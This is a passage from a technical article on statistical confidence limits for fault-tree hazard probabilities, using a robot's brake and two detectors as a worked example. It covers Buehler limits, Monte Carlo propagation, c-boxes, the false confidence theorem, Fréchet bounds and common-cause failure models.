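The maker could get a better ranking by ordering all possible results by the Bonferroni limit they would give, instead of by an estimate. A lidar that missed 1,000 people would then make a record rank much worse, whatever the camera did. This ranking gives a limit of about 0.0010 for the robot, barely above the bound for the brake alone. In the worst remaining combination, the brake fails about once in 1,000 uses, and each detector misses about 2 people in 1,000.

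With this ranking, Buehler's limit can never be higher than Bonferroni's. Among all limits that are right at least 95 percent of the time and never fall as the results get worse in the chosen ranking, Buehler's is the smallest, and Bonferroni's limit meets both conditions. If such a limit were smaller than Buehler's for some record, step 3 must have kept a combination whose P(T) is above that smaller limit. Under that combination, the smaller limit would be too low for that record and every better one, and the chance of getting one of these records is more than 5 percent, so the limit would be wrong too often.

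*Better Buehler confidence limits* (Kabaila, 2001) proves that, for large samples, ranking by an approximate upper limit gives a less conservative result than ranking by an estimate. But no ranking is best for every purpose. *When do best confidence limits exist?* (Kabaila and Lloyd, 2000) proves that, for discrete data such as failure counts, no valid upper limit is better than all others under commonly satisfied conditions.

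The maker must fix the ranking before the tests, for the same reason that it must fix the division of the 5 percent before them. A maker who calculates both 0.0030 and 0.0010 and reports the lower has no 95 percent guarantee, unless the maker has divided the 5 percent between the two calculations.

### Odd results and computing costs

Even when Buehler limits are valid, the confidence bounds can become longer as the estimated reliability rises. Reiser and Jaegar (1991) give examples in *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability*. A limit with higher confidence may also be lower than one with less confidence if the ranking of results depends on the confidence level, as it does when the maker ranks them by a 95 percent limit. Kabaila and Lloyd (2004) examine this case in *Buehler confidence limits and nesting*. Using one ranking for all levels avoids the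 problem.

The main obstacle is computation. Step 4 searches through every combination of component probabilities, and each combination requires a sum over many possible test records. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, called the method difficult to carry out for more than two components. Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Exact confidence limit for complex system reliability based on component test data*, proposed an algorithm for more complex systems and illustrated it with three components.

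An incomplete search is also unsafe, because the limit is the highest P(T) among the remaining combinations, and a search that misses the worst one reports too low a limit. Li shows this for the system whose components had 6 and 8 tests and no failures. A search might stop at the combination in which each component fails with probability 0.15, and report a 90 percent limit of 0.2775 instead of the correct 0.319. If the true probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, the system would fail with probability 0.28, which is above the reported limit. A record without failures would occur 11.3 percent of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the 10 percent that a 90 percent limit allows.

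Li's remedy is to divide the space of combinations into boxes and discard a box only after proving that it can't contain the worst combination. Whenever the search stops, the highest P(T) that the remaining boxes might contain is a safe limit. On four test problems with one or two components, the program came within 0.00001 of the exact limit in under a third of a second. Li names the number of components as the main unsolved difficulty.

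For series systems, in which any component failure causes the hazard, engineers have long used a shortcut called the Lindstrom-Madden method. It treats the whole system as one component, tested as many times as the system's least-tested component. Harris and Soms give an example with 3 failures in 10 tests of one component and 2 in 10 of another. The system's estimated failure probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, which corresponds to 4.4 failures in 10 tests. Clopper and Pearson's formula also works with fractional failure counts, and here it gives a 95 percent upper limit of 0.73. Harris and Soms put the exact limit between 0.70 and 0.73.

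Their general theorem was too broad. *Theory and counterexamples for confidence limits on system reliability* (1991), by the same two statisticians, gives counterexamples to some of their own results and to those of two predecessors. The paper's numerical examples for two components suggest that the results hold at the confidence levels people use in practice.

Other approximations work for larger systems but don't guarantee the stated confidence. *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (Gong, He and Li, 2025) reports that common formulas based on the normal distribution can give limits below 0 or above 1. Some also "bend back", meaning the stated limit on reliability gets worse as the true reliability improves.

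The bootstrap simulates new test records from the observed failure shares, so a component that has never failed also never fails in the simulated records, which is a problem for the robot's brake. Leemis, in *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, points out that 2 passes in 2 tests then count as much as 100 in 100, and calls this clearly unacceptable. Leemis uses a beta prior for such components, so the analyst again has to choose a prior where the data are least informative.

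### Fuzzy fault trees

Some analysts have no test counts, only an expert's opinion that a failure probability is "low" or "around 0.0003". A fuzzy fault tree represents these opinions as fuzzy numbers. A fuzzy number assigns each possible value a membership degree, from 0 to 1, for how well it fits the description. A common shape is a triangle, with degree 1 at the most plausible value, falling to 0 at both ends of the range.

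Cutting the triangle at a given height gives the interval of values with at least that degree of membership. A fuzzy number is therefore a stack of intervals, widest at the bottom, and the analyst can carry them through the tree one height at a time.

Suppose the brake's triangle runs from 0 to 0.0010 with its peak at 0.0003, and each detector's runs from 0.0020 to 0.0105 with its peak at 0.0050. The intervals for P(T) are then:

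| Membership degree | Brake | Each detector | P(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 | 0.00033 |
| 0.5 | 0.00015 to 0.00065 | 0.0035 to 0.0078 | 0.00016 to 0.00071 |
| Just above 0 | 0 to 0.0010 | 0.0020 to 0.0105 | 0.000004 to 0.0011 |

The bottom row repeats the calculation with all components at their upper bounds.

Repeated events also cause difficulties in fuzzy fault trees. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gives an algorithm that works upwards from the basic events, but only for trees in which no event repeats. It also shows that a standard method for other trees, which converts the tree into a decision diagram, fails with fuzzy numbers. In the paper's counterexample, one event has probability either 0 or 1, and the correct answer for the top event is either 0.25 or 1. The diagram contains that event twice, and the calculation allows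 it to have probability 0 in one place and 1 in the other, which adds two impossible answers, 0.5 and 0.75. Naive interval arithmetic produces the same error with the pump system's sensor.

Dang and colleagues (2025) solved the problem with the proof about hidden random numbers. Because P(T) never falls when an input rises, the analyst can run any correct fault tree program twice per level, once with every input at its lower end and once with every input at its upper end. On 125 randomly generated trees averaging 239 nodes, ten levels took less than 3 seconds per tree.

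The calculation is sound, but its inputs have no confidence level. Dang and colleagues describe membership as resemblance or as "trust", and they take the fuzzy inputs as given. A membership degree of 0.5 is neither a probability of 50 percent nor the fraction of repeated tests in which an interval would contain the true value. The theory also has no rule for turning 0 failures in 3,000 trials into a triangular membership function.

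An analyst could build the stack from confidence intervals, but the rule for combining levels would then give misleading results. In a fuzzy tree, an outcome's degree is the lowest degree among its inputs, so three inputs cut at the same level give an output at that level. With confidence intervals, the guaranteed confidence falls as components are added. If each input in the bottom row is a 95 percent upper bound, the guarantee for the limit of 0.0011 is only 85 percent.

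## What does Monte Carlo propagation add, and how confident is its answer?

Setting every component's failure probability to its upper bound gives P(T) for a robot with an unusually bad brake and two unusually bad detectors. Any one of them could be that bad, but it would be a coincidence if all three were. Monte Carlo propagation accounts for this by calculating P(T) for many random combinations of failure probabilities, picking plausible values more often than implausible ones. The result is a distribution for P(T) instead of a single upper bound.

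### Drawing failure probabilities at random

The analyst first describes the uncertainty about each failure probability by a distribution, such as a beta posterior or a lognormal. The computer then follows these steps:

1. Draw one value at random for each unknown failure probability.
2. Calculate P(T) from these values as if they were the true ones.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Average the results to estimate the mean of P(T), and sort them to read off percentiles.

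With the Jeffreys prior, the robot's failure probabilities have the distributions Beta(0.5, 3,000.5) for the brake and Beta(5.5, 995.5) for each detector. One draw might give 0.0002 for the brake, 0.004 for the camera and 0.006 for the lidar, which makes P(T) about 0.00022. Each draw represents a robot that the maker might have built, not an encounter with a person. Over many draws, the median of P(T) is about 0.00011, the mean 0.00020 and the 95th percentile 0.00067.

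If the draws are independent, the mean of P(T) can be calculated without sampling. P(T) is linear in the probability of each basic event, so its mean is the value the tree gives when every event has its mean probability. For the robot, that is 0.00017 + 0.0055 × 0.0055, or 0.00020. Risk analysts call this value the point estimate. Monte Carlo therefore adds the percentiles but doesn't change the mean unless some of the draws are related.

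*Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) describes other reasons the point estimate and the Monte Carlo mean can differ in NASA's models. A lognormal distribution can produce "probabilities" above 1, which the software has to discard. For a lognormal with mean 0.5 and error factor 5, this lowers the mean to 0.33. Long missions also cause a difference. If a component fails at a rate λ per hour, its failure probability over t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which levels off as λ rises, so entering the mean rate gives a higher probability than averaging over the possible rates.

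### How many draws are enough

The error of a Monte Carlo average varies inversely with the square root of the number of draws, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws. Collier and Reistle sampled a lognormal distribution with mean 0.10 and error factor 5. Their average was off by 21.5 percent after 20 draws, 3.0 percent after 1,000 and 1.0 percent after 20,000.

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of P(T), the number of draws that puts the average within a fraction r of μ, with 90 percent confidence, is about

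N = (1.645 × σ / (r × μ))².

For the robot, σ is about 1.2 times μ, and an accuracy of 2 percent takes about 10,000 draws. Wider distributions need many more. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) gives 170,000 draws for a lognormal with an error factor of 10 and a relative deviation of 2 percent. This agrees with the formula if the 2 percent is the full width of the confidence interval, or 1 percent either way. Deng adds that redundancy greatly increases the number of draws needed, and that in a large tree the dominant cut set largely determines that number.

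Estimating a high percentile can take more draws than estimating the mean, because only a few draws land near that percentile. For the robot, estimating the 95th percentile to an accuracy of 2 percent takes about 22,000 draws. This takes little time on a modern computer for a tree of this size, but extra draws reduce only the noise of the calculation, not the uncertainty that comes from having just 3,000 tests of the brake.

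When computer time was scarce, analysts often worked with moments instead. Apostolakis and Lee (1977), in *Methods for the Estimation of Confidence Bounds for the Top-Event Unavailability*, calculated the mean and variance of the top event's probability and used them to derive confidence bounds. One method used inequalities that hold for any distribution with those moments. For the robot, Cantelli's inequality puts the 95th percentile at no more than μ + 4.36σ, which is 0.0012, almost twice the Monte Carlo value. Their other method fitted a curve from a flexible family, the Johnson distributions, and agreed well with Monte Carlo in several examples.

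### Two components, one estimate

So far, each component has had its own test record. Suppose the maker replaces the camera with a second lidar of the same model. The two lidar detectors share one unknown miss probability p, and the same 1,000 trials with 5 misses are evidence for both. This creates estimate dependence, which means that the analyst makes the same error in estimating p for both detectors, even if the detectors miss people independently.

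The computer must therefore draw p once per round and use it in both places. The AND gate then gives p × p, and its average is

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p.

With separate draws, the variance term disappears. Using the same draw for both lidars raises the mean probability of a double miss from 0.000030 to 0.000036, and the 95th percentile from about 0.00007 to 0.0001. The increase is modest because five misses are enough to estimate p fairly well.

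The gap between the gate's mean and its point estimate is much larger when p is less certain. Collier and Reistle put two events in an AND gate, with one shared lognormal probability p of mean 0.10 and error factor 5. The point estimate for the gate is 0.10² = 0.010. The variance of p is 0.016, so the gate's mean is 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.026, and 20,000 simulated rounds gave the same answer. An analyst who relied on the point estimate would understate the mean by a factor of 2.6.

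Components that have never failed are a particularly bad case. Suppose a hazard requires m identical channels to fail together, and the maker has tested the model n times without a failure. Take Beta(1, n) as the distribution of p, which is the right edge of the c-box and nearly the posterior from a uniform prior. Its mean is 1/(n + 1), so the point estimate for the gate is 1/(n + 1)^m. The correct mean is

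(1/(n + 1)) × (2/(n + 2)) × ... × (m/(n + m)).

The numerators multiply to m factorial, and for large n the denominators multiply to almost (n + 1)^m. The point estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about 2 for two channels, 6 for three and 24 for four.

The product also shows where the factor comes from. The first channel fails with probability 1/(n + 1). Its failure is evidence that the model is less reliable than its perfect record suggested, so the probability that the next channel fails doubles. A second failure raises the probability to three times the original. These increases occur even if no channel's failure causes another's.

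The factor also depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 3 for two channels and 15 for three, because this prior leaves p more uncertain relative to its mean.

Sharing a test record also changes the upper limit. If two different components have each passed n tests, the 95th percentile of the product of their c-box edges is about 4.0/n². If they share one record of n tests, it is (3.0/n)², or 9.0/n². The second figure keeps its full 95 percent confidence because p is the only unknown, and the bound on p² is too low only when the bound on p is too low.

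### What nuclear guidance requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares mean values with its acceptance guidelines, so an understated mean can affect a decision. The mean is often a fairly high percentile (the 76th for a lognormal with an error factor of 10), but it has no stated confidence level.

*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, covers shared estimates. If analysts estimate the failure rates of all similar pumps from one pool of data, the software should draw that rate once and apply it to every pump. The US standard for nuclear risk assessment, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, grades analyses by capability category. In Category II, analysts must estimate the mean core damage frequency, accounting for the correlation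 that shared estimates create "when significant". In Category III, they must always calculate the mean by propagating the distributions.

The regulator accepts a point estimate if analysts can show that the correlation is unimportant, for instance because most of the risk comes from cut sets without shared parameters. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) concludes that an analyst in any category has to identify the events that share data and check whether they matter in the significant cut sets. The standard counts a cut set as significant if it contributes more than 1 percent of the core damage frequency or is among the largest that together make up 95 percent.

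Choi also points to a less obvious error, which can occur when software drops cut sets below a frequency cutoff to save time. If the software ignores the correlation when it calculates those frequencies, it may drop a cut set that belonged in the analysis, and later sampling can't restore it.

For whole plants, the effect is usually small. EPRI reports that core damage frequency increased by less than 10 percent in several plant models. Core damage has many causes, and most cut sets don't contain two events with a shared parameter. Plants also collect their own data for important equipment, which splits one large pool of similar components into several smaller ones. Analysts usually include common-cause failures of similar components as separate events, and these tend to contribute more to the mean than the correlation does.

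EPRI calculated how much of the total risk can come from cut sets with shared parameters before the mean is more than 10 percent above the point estimate:

| Error factor of the shared parameter | Two events share it | Three events share it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 18% | about 3% |
| 5 | about 8% | about 1% |
| 10 | about 2% | much less than 1% |

The top left entry is easy to check. When two events share a lognormal, the correlation multiplies the mean of their product by e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of ln p. With an error factor of 3, this multiplier is 1.56, so the affected cut sets grow by 56 percent. 56 percent of 18 percent is 10 percent.

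A small average effect for plants is therefore weak evidence that the effect will be small for a system with a few redundant, identical parts. EPRI notes a significant effect for accidents in which two valves rupture at once and reactor coolant escapes into a connected system. The effect can also be larger when analysts calculate the change in risk from a plant modification, since that change may come from only a few cut sets.

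### The 95th percentile as a confidence bound

Apostolakis and Lee called the limits they calculated for the top event "confidence bounds". Whether such limits are confidence bounds depends on the input distributions. A percentile of P(T) computed from Bayesian posteriors is a statement of belief and has no guaranteed error rate.

The robot's 95th percentile for P(T), 0.00067, isn't a 95 percent confidence bound, because the weakness of the Jeffreys prior used for the brake also affects the sampled values of P(T). If the brake's true failure probability is 0.0007 and each detector misses 5 people in 1,000, the 95th percentile is below the true P(T) in about 12 percent of repeated tests, more than the 5 percent that a 95 percent confidence bound allows.

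Confidence boxes (c-boxes) are the obvious replacement. Ferson and colleagues report that Michael Balch, who introduced them, proved that propagating independent c-boxes through a function produces another valid c-box. The analyst therefore doesn't need to raise the confidence level of each input first.

The calculation is the same as before, except that in each round we pick a random level between 0 and 1 for each component and read both edges of its box at that level, which gives an interval. For an upper limit in a coherent tree, only the right edges matter. For an incoherent tree, such as Jackson's pump system, we have to check every combination of interval ends in each round.

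The robot's right edges are Beta(1, 3,000) for the brake and Beta(6, 995) for each detector, which give a 95th percentile of about 0.001035 for P(T). That is slightly above the brake's own bound of 0.000998, well below the 0.0015 from the Bonferroni method, and also below the 0.0011 from the three uncorrected bounds.

The saving grows with the number of components. If a hazard occurs when any one of several components fails, and each has passed n tests without a failure, the 95 percent limits are approximately:

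| Components | Bonferroni | C-boxes | Buehler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 3.0/n | 3.0/n |
| 2 | 7.4/n | 4.7/n | 3.0/n |
| 10 | 53/n | 16/n | 3.0/n |
| 100 | 760/n | 117/n | 3.0/n |

The c-box limit still rises because each right edge includes one imaginary failure. With 100 components and n = 3,000, these put the limit at 0.038. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior for every component gives almost the same distribution, with a mean of about 0.033. The prior's effect can therefore be negligible for one component but dominate the result when 100 are combined.

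### Conditions on the c-box result

Balch's theorem requires the boxes to be independent, so each component needs its own test record. If two components share a record, they also share a box, and the analyst must draw from it once for both.

For counts of failures, the analyst also has to use the correct edges, not a single curve between them. Fay makes the same point in the manual for software that implements melding, a related method that combines two one-sample confidence procedures. In the example for binomial counts, Fay uses separate upper and lower confidence distributions and notes that discrete data require this for valid intervals.

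A third condition concerns what a "valid" result allows the analyst to conclude. Suppose that before the tests the analyst chooses a set of combinations of levels that contains 95 percent of all possible draws. In at least 95 percent of repeated tests, the values of P(T) that come from this set will include the true one. This guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the 95th percentile of P(T), because that percentile comes from the combinations that give the lowest 95 percent of results, and the test data can change which combinations those are.

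The difference can be large. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, consider two satellites whose relative position has two unknown coordinates, each measured with normal error. Each coordinate has an exact confidence distribution, but combining the two into a distribution for the distance between the satellites gives intervals with poor coverage. In their example, the true distance is 1.99, the measured distance is 5.00 and the error in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 2.5. The combined distribution gives a 90 percent interval from 2.01 to 9.57, which misses the true distance, while a confidence distribution built directly for the distance gives 0 to 8.63.

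Unlike distance, which can rise or fall as a coordinate increases, P(T) in a coherent tree never falls when an input rises. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a confidence limit will be reliable. For example, we can measure two quantities with normal error and use their confidence distributions to find a 95 percent upper limit on the smaller one. The smaller value never falls when either quantity rises, yet if the two quantities are equal, this limit is too low 20 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

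The imaginary failure in each right edge gives fault trees with few recorded failures a margin that this example lacks. For m components in series with equal numbers of tests, this margin is provably enough if failures are rare. If K failures occurred in total, the c-box limit is the one a single component would get with K + m − 1 failures. The exact limit requires only K, so the c-box limit can't be too low more often than stated. With two components and no failures, the limit would be too low only if P(T) exceeded 4.7/n, and a system that bad would pass all the tests only 0.9 percent of the time.

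The robot's fault tree has both an OR gate and an AND gate, so this argument doesn't cover it. But the c-box limit's error rate is easy to calculate for particular cases. If each detector misses 5 people in 1,000 and the brake's failure probability is anywhere between 0.0009 and 0.0012, the limit is too low in at most about 4 percent of repeated tests.

Published simulations also support the method, though for a simpler problem. Ferson and colleagues compared the means of two normal populations, using four observations from each. Calculating a separate interval for each mean, widened to give 95 percent confidence overall, put the difference between 0.37 and 6.67. Combining the two confidence distributions narrowed this to between 1.10 and 5.94. In repeated simulations, intervals from the combined distributions contained the true difference about 95 percent of the time. Normal means have precise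 confidence distributions, so these results are weak evidence for how the method performs with sparse failure counts in a large tree. A maker who relies on c-boxes for a more complicated system should simulate how often the resulting intervals contain the true value, using a range of assumed failure probabilities.

### The false confidence theorem

A broader objection applies to any method that uses a probability distribution to describe an unknown but fixed quantity. It arose from satellite navigation, where operators calculate the probability that two objects will collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Coverage Probability Fails to Ensure Reliable Inference*, examine probability dilution, in which worse data can make a collision look less likely.

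The reason is geometric. A collision means that the true distance is smaller than the combined radius R of the two objects. When measurements are poor, the posterior distribution for the relative position spreads over a large area, and very little of it falls inside a circle of radius R. In the simplified model that Cunen and colleagues use, with a flat prior and a measurement error of standard deviation σ in each direction, the probability of a collision can never exceed

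1 − e^(−R²/(2σ²)).

Once σ is more than about 3.1 times R, the calculation gives at least 95 percent probability to "no collision" whatever the measurements show, even if the satellites are heading straight for each other. Lowering the alarm threshold only raises the value of σ at which the problem appears. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, no measurement can set off the alarm once σ is more than about 71 times R.

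Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of measurements at each of several noise levels, for satellites that were barely on a collision course. As the noise rose, the Bayesian calculation assigned a higher and higher probability to a miss. At every noise level, the confidence distribution for the distance gave more than 95 percent confidence in a miss in only 5 percent of data sets. *Space Oddity?*, another statistical paper on the problem, likewise finds that the usual estimate of the collision probability can be badly biased, but that the miss distance can be inferred accurately.

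Balch and colleagues regard dilution as one case of a general result, the false confidence theorem. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) states it for posteriors with a bounded density. The theorem holds for any probability below 1, say 99 percent, and any frequency below 1, say 99.9 percent. Whatever the parameter's true value, some false claim about it will have a posterior probability of at least 99 percent in at least 99.9 percent of repeated samples.

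The proof uses the false claim that the parameter lies outside a small neighbourhood around its true value. Because the posterior density is bounded, the neighbourhood can be made small enough to contain almost no posterior probability. If the true failure probability of the robot's brake were 0.0004, for example, the false claim could be that this probability differs from 0.0004 by more than one in a billion. Almost any posterior would assign that claim a probability close to 1.

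Bayesians have found this unimpressive. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been almost sure that the bullet would land outside that circle, and being wrong about that isn't paradoxical. The same reply defends the low collision probability on the grounds that most pairs of satellites don't collide, so someone who knows nothing about a particular pair should expect them to miss.

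The first part of this reply is right that the proof doesn't show that any claim of practical interest is affected. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that the theorem shows only that affected claims exist. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) accepts that very large false claims are trivial cases. But some affected claims are of practical interest, including collision. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) rejects the criticism that only trivial claims are affected, and shows the effect for a standard Bayesian posterior in 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 normal observations each.

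The second part depends on where the prior came from. If an operator knows how often pairs of satellites on such approaches collide, and uses that frequency, a low probability is justified. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023) concedes in general that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. With a flat prior over positions, though, the low probability comes from the size of the area the prior covers, not from a record of past collisions. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced risk assessors know this, and they treat a high collision probability as a warning but don't treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

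The same dilution can occur at an AND gate in a fault tree. Suppose a hazard requires ten redundant components to fail together, and nobody has tested any of them. If an analyst expresses this ignorance as ten independent uniform priors, the hazard probability has a mean of 1/1,024 and a 95th percentile of 0.0044. The analyst is thus 95 percent sure that the system is fairly safe, without any test data. Adding more untested components to the gate would make the system look even safer.

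The c-boxes for ten untested components run from 0 to 1, and so does the result for the hazard. The upper limit falls to 0.0044 only when each component has passed one test, because the right edge of a c-box after a single success is the uniform distribution that the Bayesian started with.

A careful Bayesian would object to the choice of priors. Using ten independent uniform priors means assuming that learning one component's failure probability reveals nothing about the other nine, which is hard to defend if all ten are the same model. If the components instead share one failure probability p with a uniform prior, the mean of p^10 is 1/11 and its 95th percentile is 0.60.

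## What if the components fail together?

Every limit on P(T) so far assumes that the camera and lidar detectors miss people independently. The maker has no evidence for this, because it tested the two detectors on different people.

### Fréchet bounds

Suppose an analyst knows the probabilities p and q of two events X and Y, but not how the events are related. Both can occur only on occasions when X occurs and only on occasions when Y occurs, so P(X and Y) can't exceed the smaller of p and q. It also has a lower limit. P(X or Y) equals p + q − P(X and Y), and this can't exceed 1, so P(X and Y) is at least p + q − 1. Therefore

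max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(p, q).

Putting these two limits back into the rule for "or" gives

max(p, q) ≤ P(X or Y) ≤ min(1, p + q).

Maurice Fréchet published these bounds in 1935. Nobody can tighten them without more information, because every value within them is possible. P(X and Y) reaches its upper limit when the rarer event occurs only with the other one. For rare events, it reaches its lower limit when the two never occur together.

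If each of the two detectors misses 5 people in 1,000, the probability that at least one of them misses a person is between 0.005 and 0.010. If their misses are independent, it is 0.009975, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence at an OR gate understates the worst case by a quarter of a percent. At the AND gate, the same mistake understates the worst case by the factor of 200 calculated earlier.

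If two components at an AND gate each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is p² if the failures are independent and p in the worst case, which is 1/p times higher. Not knowing how the failures depend on each other therefore matters more when the components are more reliable. For two detectors that each miss one person in 10,000, the worst case would be 10,000 times the independent value.

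If the dependence between the robot's components is unknown, entering the 95 percent upper confidence bounds gives a limit of 0.0010 + 0.0105 = 0.0115, compared with 0.0011 under independence. The AND gate now contributes the smaller of the two detectors' bounds, so the second detector does not lower the limit. The maker might as well leave it out of the calculation and bound only the brake and the camera, each at 97.5 percent confidence, which gives a limit of about 0.013 with 95 percent confidence overall.

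### Correlation at an AND gate

An analyst may be willing to say that failures are only weakly related. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r between two variables that equal 1 when their event occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Their covariance is P(X and Y) − pq, and their standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Since r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations,

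P(X and Y) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, take this formula from a 1995 paper on credit defaults and build a correlated AND gate from it. For the robot's detectors, with p = q = 0.005, it gives:

| r | Probability that both miss | Multiple of the independent value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000025 | 1 |
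| 0.01 | 0.000075 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.00052 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.0015 | 61 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

Here a correlation of 0.01 triples the probability of a double miss, though it would count as negligible in most statistical work. When p = q, the formula gives a probability of p + r(1 − p) that one detector misses a person the other has missed. This is close to r when misses are rare, so with a correlation of 0.3, the lidar misses about 3 in 10 of the people the camera misses.

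Not every r between −1 and 1 is possible. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, for which r = −1 produces a "probability" of −0.123. To find the possible range of r, the analyst sets the formula equal to each Fréchet bound and solves for r, which in this example gives −0.327 to 0.763. If the user enters an r outside this range, the correlated gate returns the nearest Fréchet bound.

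For the robot's detectors, r can range from −0.005 to 1. If the camera instead missed 1 person in 100 and the lidar 1 in 1,000, r could be no higher than 0.31, and at that value the camera would miss every person the lidar missed. So when failure rates differ a lot, a modest r can mean that the dependence is as strong as possible.

At an OR gate, P(X or Y) is p + q minus the result for "and". Raising r therefore raises the probability at an AND gate and lowers it at an OR gate. If the analyst knows only intervals for p, q and r, their upper ends give the upper limit at the AND gate. Letting r take any possible value gives the Fréchet bounds.

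### The pressure tank

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues tried the method on a fault tree for a pressure tank from the US nuclear regulator's 1981 handbook. The system fails if the tank fails, if one particular relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. They gave every component an interval of possible failure probabilities and compared three assumptions about how the events depend on each other. In a second version, they replaced the intervals for the three relays with confidence boxes (c-boxes) and asked how probable it was that the system met a target of 0.0001.

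| Event dependence | System failure probability | Probability of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0000295 to 0.0000405 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Mixed assumptions | 0.0000295 to 0.0000655 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Unknown | 0.0000250 to 0.00019 | 0 to 1 |

If the components fail independently, the analyst can be fairly sure the system meets the target, but if their dependence is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the analysis gives no information.

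The AND gate above the pressure switch accounts for almost all of the rise in the upper limit. The switch fails with probability up to 0.00015. If it fails independently of the other parts, the gate adds about 0.00000003 to the system's failure probability. In the worst case under the Fréchet bounds, the switch fails only when another part has failed too, and the gate adds the full 0.00015. The mixed assumptions include a correlation of 0.15 at this gate, and the gate then adds about 0.000025.

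The Fréchet result allows for anything the analyst has not ruled out, even if it may be physically far-fetched. It is hard to see why every failure of a pressure switch should coincide with the failure of a relay or another switch. But an engineer who rejects the worst case for this reason is adding knowledge about the system, and ought to include it in the analysis as a limit on r.

The tank calculation varied only event dependence. For a single AND gate with two c-boxes, the same paper also let the estimates depend on each other in any way, while keeping the failures independent. This widened the result greatly, and the paper concludes that estimate dependence can matter as much as r does. Its c-boxes came from samples of only 6 and 20 trials. With the robot's 1,000 trials per detector, unknown estimate dependence raises the 95 percent limit on a double miss only from about 0.00008 to 0.00014,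 a small change compared with the effect of unknown event dependence.

### Common-cause models

The usual engineering remedy is to give the shared cause its own place in the tree. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the redundant components at once, and the rest are independent. For two components with failure probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

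With p = 0.005 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.0005 + 0.00002, or 0.00052. A correlation of 0.1 gives the same result, because β and r are nearly equal for two equally reliable components that rarely fail.

The robot's tree then gains a basic event, "something hides the person from both detectors", with probability βp. This event is a minimal cut set by itself, like the brake failure. All the basic events are independent again, so standard software can handle the tree. β is hard to estimate because the analyst needs records of components failing together, and these are rare for any new design.

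Earthquakes are an extreme common cause of failure because they shake everything in a plant at once. According to Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, nuclear analysts usually assume that identical components standing side by side all fail if one does, and that different components, or similar ones in different places, fail independently. Assuming joint failure is sometimes too cautious, and assuming independence is sometimes not cautious enough. Budnitz and colleagues recommend listing the sources of variation for each component, such as the building's response to shaking, and working out which of them the components share.

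For three identical components side by side, they calculated how often an earthquake would disable all three:

| Failures per million years | Independent | Shared variation modelled | One fails, all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components fail | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| At least one fails (another set of components) | 7.79 | 6.49 | 4.34 |

The second row shows again that independence is the cautious assumption at an OR gate. In the first row, the highest value is only about four times the lowest, which is surprisingly little for an AND gate with three inputs. The difference is small because "independent" here means independent in an earthquake of a given strength. The calculation averages over weak and strong earthquakes, and a strong one is likely to break all three components anyway, so all three columns already include much of the dependence.

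### Difficult inputs

The same reasoning applies to software, with the input's difficulty in place of the earthquake's strength. For decades, engineers have had separate teams write several versions of a critical program, hoping the versions would fail independently. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* why the versions usually don't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

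Their argument starts with a difficulty θ(x) for each input x, which is the probability that a randomly chosen team would write a program that fails on x. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the answer under independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. (The identity is the one that appeared for two lidars sharing one estimate, but the variance there described uncertainty about a single number, while here it describes real differences between inputs.)

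When one program fails, that is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the size of the effect with a made-up program that has five possible inputs. One input, which makes up 99 percent of use, never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Its overall probability of failure is then 0.0058, about the same as that of the robot's detectors. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.000034, but it is actually 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

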